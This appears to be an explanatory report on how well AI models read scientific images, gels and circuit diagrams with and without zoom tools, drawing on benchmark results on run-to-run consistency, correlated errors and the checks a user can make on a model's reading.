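The largest measured gains come from scientific images. In *VIALS*, Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026) wrote 161 questions about pictures life scientists work with, including gels, plots, molecular structures and maps of circular DNA. Many of these questions, like those about circuits, depend on matching labels to marks, reading scales or following branches. The table shows average accuracy over three runs and how many times more tokens each model used with tools.

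| Model | Without tools | With tools | Token use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.4% | 65.8% | 139 times |
| Kimi K3 | 20.9% | 64.2% | 28 times |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.5% | 60.7% | 432 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 49.1% | 40 times |
| GLM-4.6V | 10.8% | 7.0% | 10 times |

GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended on the software that ran the tools. It scored 49.1% in OpenAI's Codex but 40.4% in OpenCode, the program used for the other models in the table. GLM-4.6V did worse with tools than without them, so a weak model may not benefit from them.

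A language model sorted the errors that each tested model made without tools. It attributed between 83% and 93% of each model's errors to reading or interpreting the picture, and at most 10.7% to arithmetic or units. Better views of the picture could therefore help a lot, but the gains in the table may also come from longer reasoning and from calculations in code.

*VisualNeedle* (2026) tested how much the crops contribute by letting models request them as usual but returning black images, and accuracy dropped. When the tool returned random parts of the picture instead, GPT-5.4 scored 23.67% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.67%, above their scores without tools but below their scores with real crops. The content of the crops therefore matters, though it may not account for the whole gain.

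Other work found that crops often contribute little. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) reports that in many runs the returned image didn't determine the answer, and that models could solve many of the questions without it. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) cites findings that training models to use image tools mostly improves the models' own abilities and that the returned images add less. These results are compatible with *VisualNeedle*'s, since a crop can be essential for some questions and useless for others. Still, a long record of crops and measurements is weak evidence that the model read the board correctly.

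The available score for agents working with technical drawings comes from Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (November 2026), which let models run code and view images in 200 tasks with schematics, architectural drawings, scans and other files. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, meeting 57% of the harder grading criteria by weight. The models also had to produce reports, spreadsheets and slides, so they could lose points without misreading a drawing.

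### Three runs of the same task

An average over three runs doesn't show whether a model solves the same tasks each time. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (6 November 2026) tested newer models with code and image tools on the 161 VIALS tasks. Each model tried every task three times and got credit for a task only if all three answers were right. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 64% (103 tasks) and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% (101 tasks). Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45%, although it and Astra each solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once.

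More inspection didn't reliably lead to better results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 60% and 59%, but Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. One task shows how this can happen. It asked for the molecular weight of the protein in spot 22 on a gel, a sheet on which proteins separate by size. The model had to find the spot and compare its height with a scale in kilodaltons (kDa).

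GPT-6 Astra took six turns to open the image, enlarge it four times and correctly answer 40–50 kDa. The file measured only 412 × 409 pixels, so the enlargement added visual tokens but no detail. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached the same answer in 18 turns by measuring the scale's bands, drawing reference lines and calculating the weight. It placed the printed "22" at about 53 kDa and the faint spot itself at about 48.7 kDa.

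Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and viewed 20 images, using grids, thresholds and reference lines, before answering 50–70 kDa. Its final answer cited the printed label and the line leading from it, so it had apparently measured the annotation instead of the spot, a mistake that careful measurement can't fix. On a whiteboard, a model could enlarge a value and read it correctly but assign it to the wrong resistor.

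The two ways of counting success also reveal something about the errors. Suppose every task had the same chance p of a correct answer, and the three runs were independent. The chance of solving a task at least once would be

1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.75

which gives p = 0.37. The chance of solving it all three times would then be p³, or about 5%. GPT-6 Astra managed 63%, so the tasks can't all have had the same independent chance. Astra solved most of them every time and some of them never.

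Across three runs, Astra got about 63 of every 100 tasks right every time, 12 right sometimes and 25 wrong every time. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the numbers are about 45, 30 and 25. Of the tasks each model failed at least once, Astra failed about two thirds in all three runs, and Kimi failed a little under half. Repeating a question therefore exposes a smaller share of the failures in Astra, the more consistent model.

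This problem also appears with easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 elementary prompts, some with images, in groups of four similar ones. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries, but on average they answered every prompt correctly on every repeat in only 85.8% of the groups. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers from all 18 models, and longer reasoning helped much less with it than with text. The prompts aren't typical of everyday use, because each group started from a question that at least one of five models had failed.

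### When runs agree on a wrong reading

If all three attempts at a task fail, the wrong answers could still differ from one another, and a user would notice. The VIALS-AA scores don't show how often the wrong answers matched, but even a few matches make agreement between attempts a weaker check on whether an answer is right.

Suppose a model misreads 10 of 100 labels in each of two runs. If the errors fall on different labels each time, the runs disagree on 20 labels and agree on 80, all of them correct. If instead 6 labels get the same wrong value both times, and the other 4 errors in each run fall on different labels, the runs disagree on 8 labels and agree on 92, of which 6 are wrong. The error rate among the labels they agree on is then still about 6.5%, compared with 10% in a single run.

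Rewording the question doesn't make readings reliable either. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) asked models opposite questions about optical illusions, such as whether two things were the same and whether they were different. Models often reversed their answer to match the wording but were wrong both times.

Giving a model a different view of the image can reduce errors more than running it again. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) had models click on the right button or menu item in a screenshot. Some errors on particular objects recurred in repeated calls, even with the newest models, both in this task and in others such as counting shapes. Voting among three clicks lowered the miss rate by at most 13%. Letting the model choose a second time from an enlarged crop lowered it by 65% for Gemini 3.8 and 41% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but made no significant difference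 for GPT-6.1. The task involved buttons rather than wires, but a screenshot is similar to a diagram in that the model has to find one small labelled item among many.

### Checks a user can make

Taking a straight, close photo takes little effort. If the circuit fills twice the width of the picture, the 6 is 28 pixels high after shrinking instead of 14. The evidence on tilt comes from pages of text, where a slanted camera made some models perform worse and flattening the image recovered much of the loss. None of the tests described here compared photos of the same whiteboard from different distances and angles, so the benefit for diagrams is plausible but untested. Unlike a crop, a second photo of a crowded corner can record detail that the first photo missed.

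Direct tests of transcribing before solving have given mixed results. On photographed school questions, it helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and hurt o4-mini. In *Diagram-MMU*, writing the diagram as code before answering lowered the scores of four of the six models. Listing items before counting them works better when the model reads the items correctly but miscounts them. In one of Shi and colleagues' drawings, which had 173 shapes, GPT-6.1 listed every shape correctly and then stated counts that added up to 188. Across 50 such drawings, asking for the list first and counting it with code removed 98.8% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's counting error and 85.2% of GPT-6.1's. This made little difference on aerial and document images, where the lists left out objects.

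A user checking the model's list of components against the whiteboard circuit has to compare four values and eight connection points. Asking the model to check its own list is less dependable. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which models often failed to correct their own mistakes.

A second model is a better checker than a second run of the same model. In the click test, a cheaper model from another family flagged 61% of GPT-6.1's misses, while a second call to GPT-6.1 flagged 17%. The cheaper model also raised more false alarms. When two models disagree, the user still doesn't know which one is right, and voting only partly solves this. On 600 screenshots, GPT-6.1 with a zoom missed 82 targets, a vote among three models missed 74, and a method that scored and compared the three models' answers missed 56.

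Different models can also make the same mistake. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) found 11 questions on which three separately trained models were all wrong and confident, including cases where they gave the same answer. Because the paper searched for such cases, its results show that agreement between models can mislead, but not how often. No study described here tests a second model on a photographed circuit.

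Comparing a model's redrawing of a diagram with the original has not been tested as a way to find misreadings. The studies of redrawing measured only how accurate the new drawing was. The comparison should make a wrong connection easy to spot. For example, if the model read all three resistors as connected in a single loop, its drawing would have no branches. The comparison would be less useful if the drawing program made its own mistake, or if the model copied the picture's appearance instead of drawing the connections it used in its solution.

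Substituting the answer back into the circuit is also untested here, but a worked example shows what it can catch. If a model read the circuit correctly but answered 2.82 A, R1 would drop 11.3 V and leave 0.7 V across the parallel pair. The branches would then carry only about 0.18 A together, so 2.82 A must be wrong. An answer based on a misread value, such as 72 Ω for R3, would still pass if checked against that same value, so the user has to substitute values read from the board.

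A correct answer doesn't prove that the model read the picture correctly. *Do You See Me* (2025) examined written solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and found a visual misreading in 29.0% of those that reached the right answer. The misreading may not matter until the user asks another question about the same diagram.
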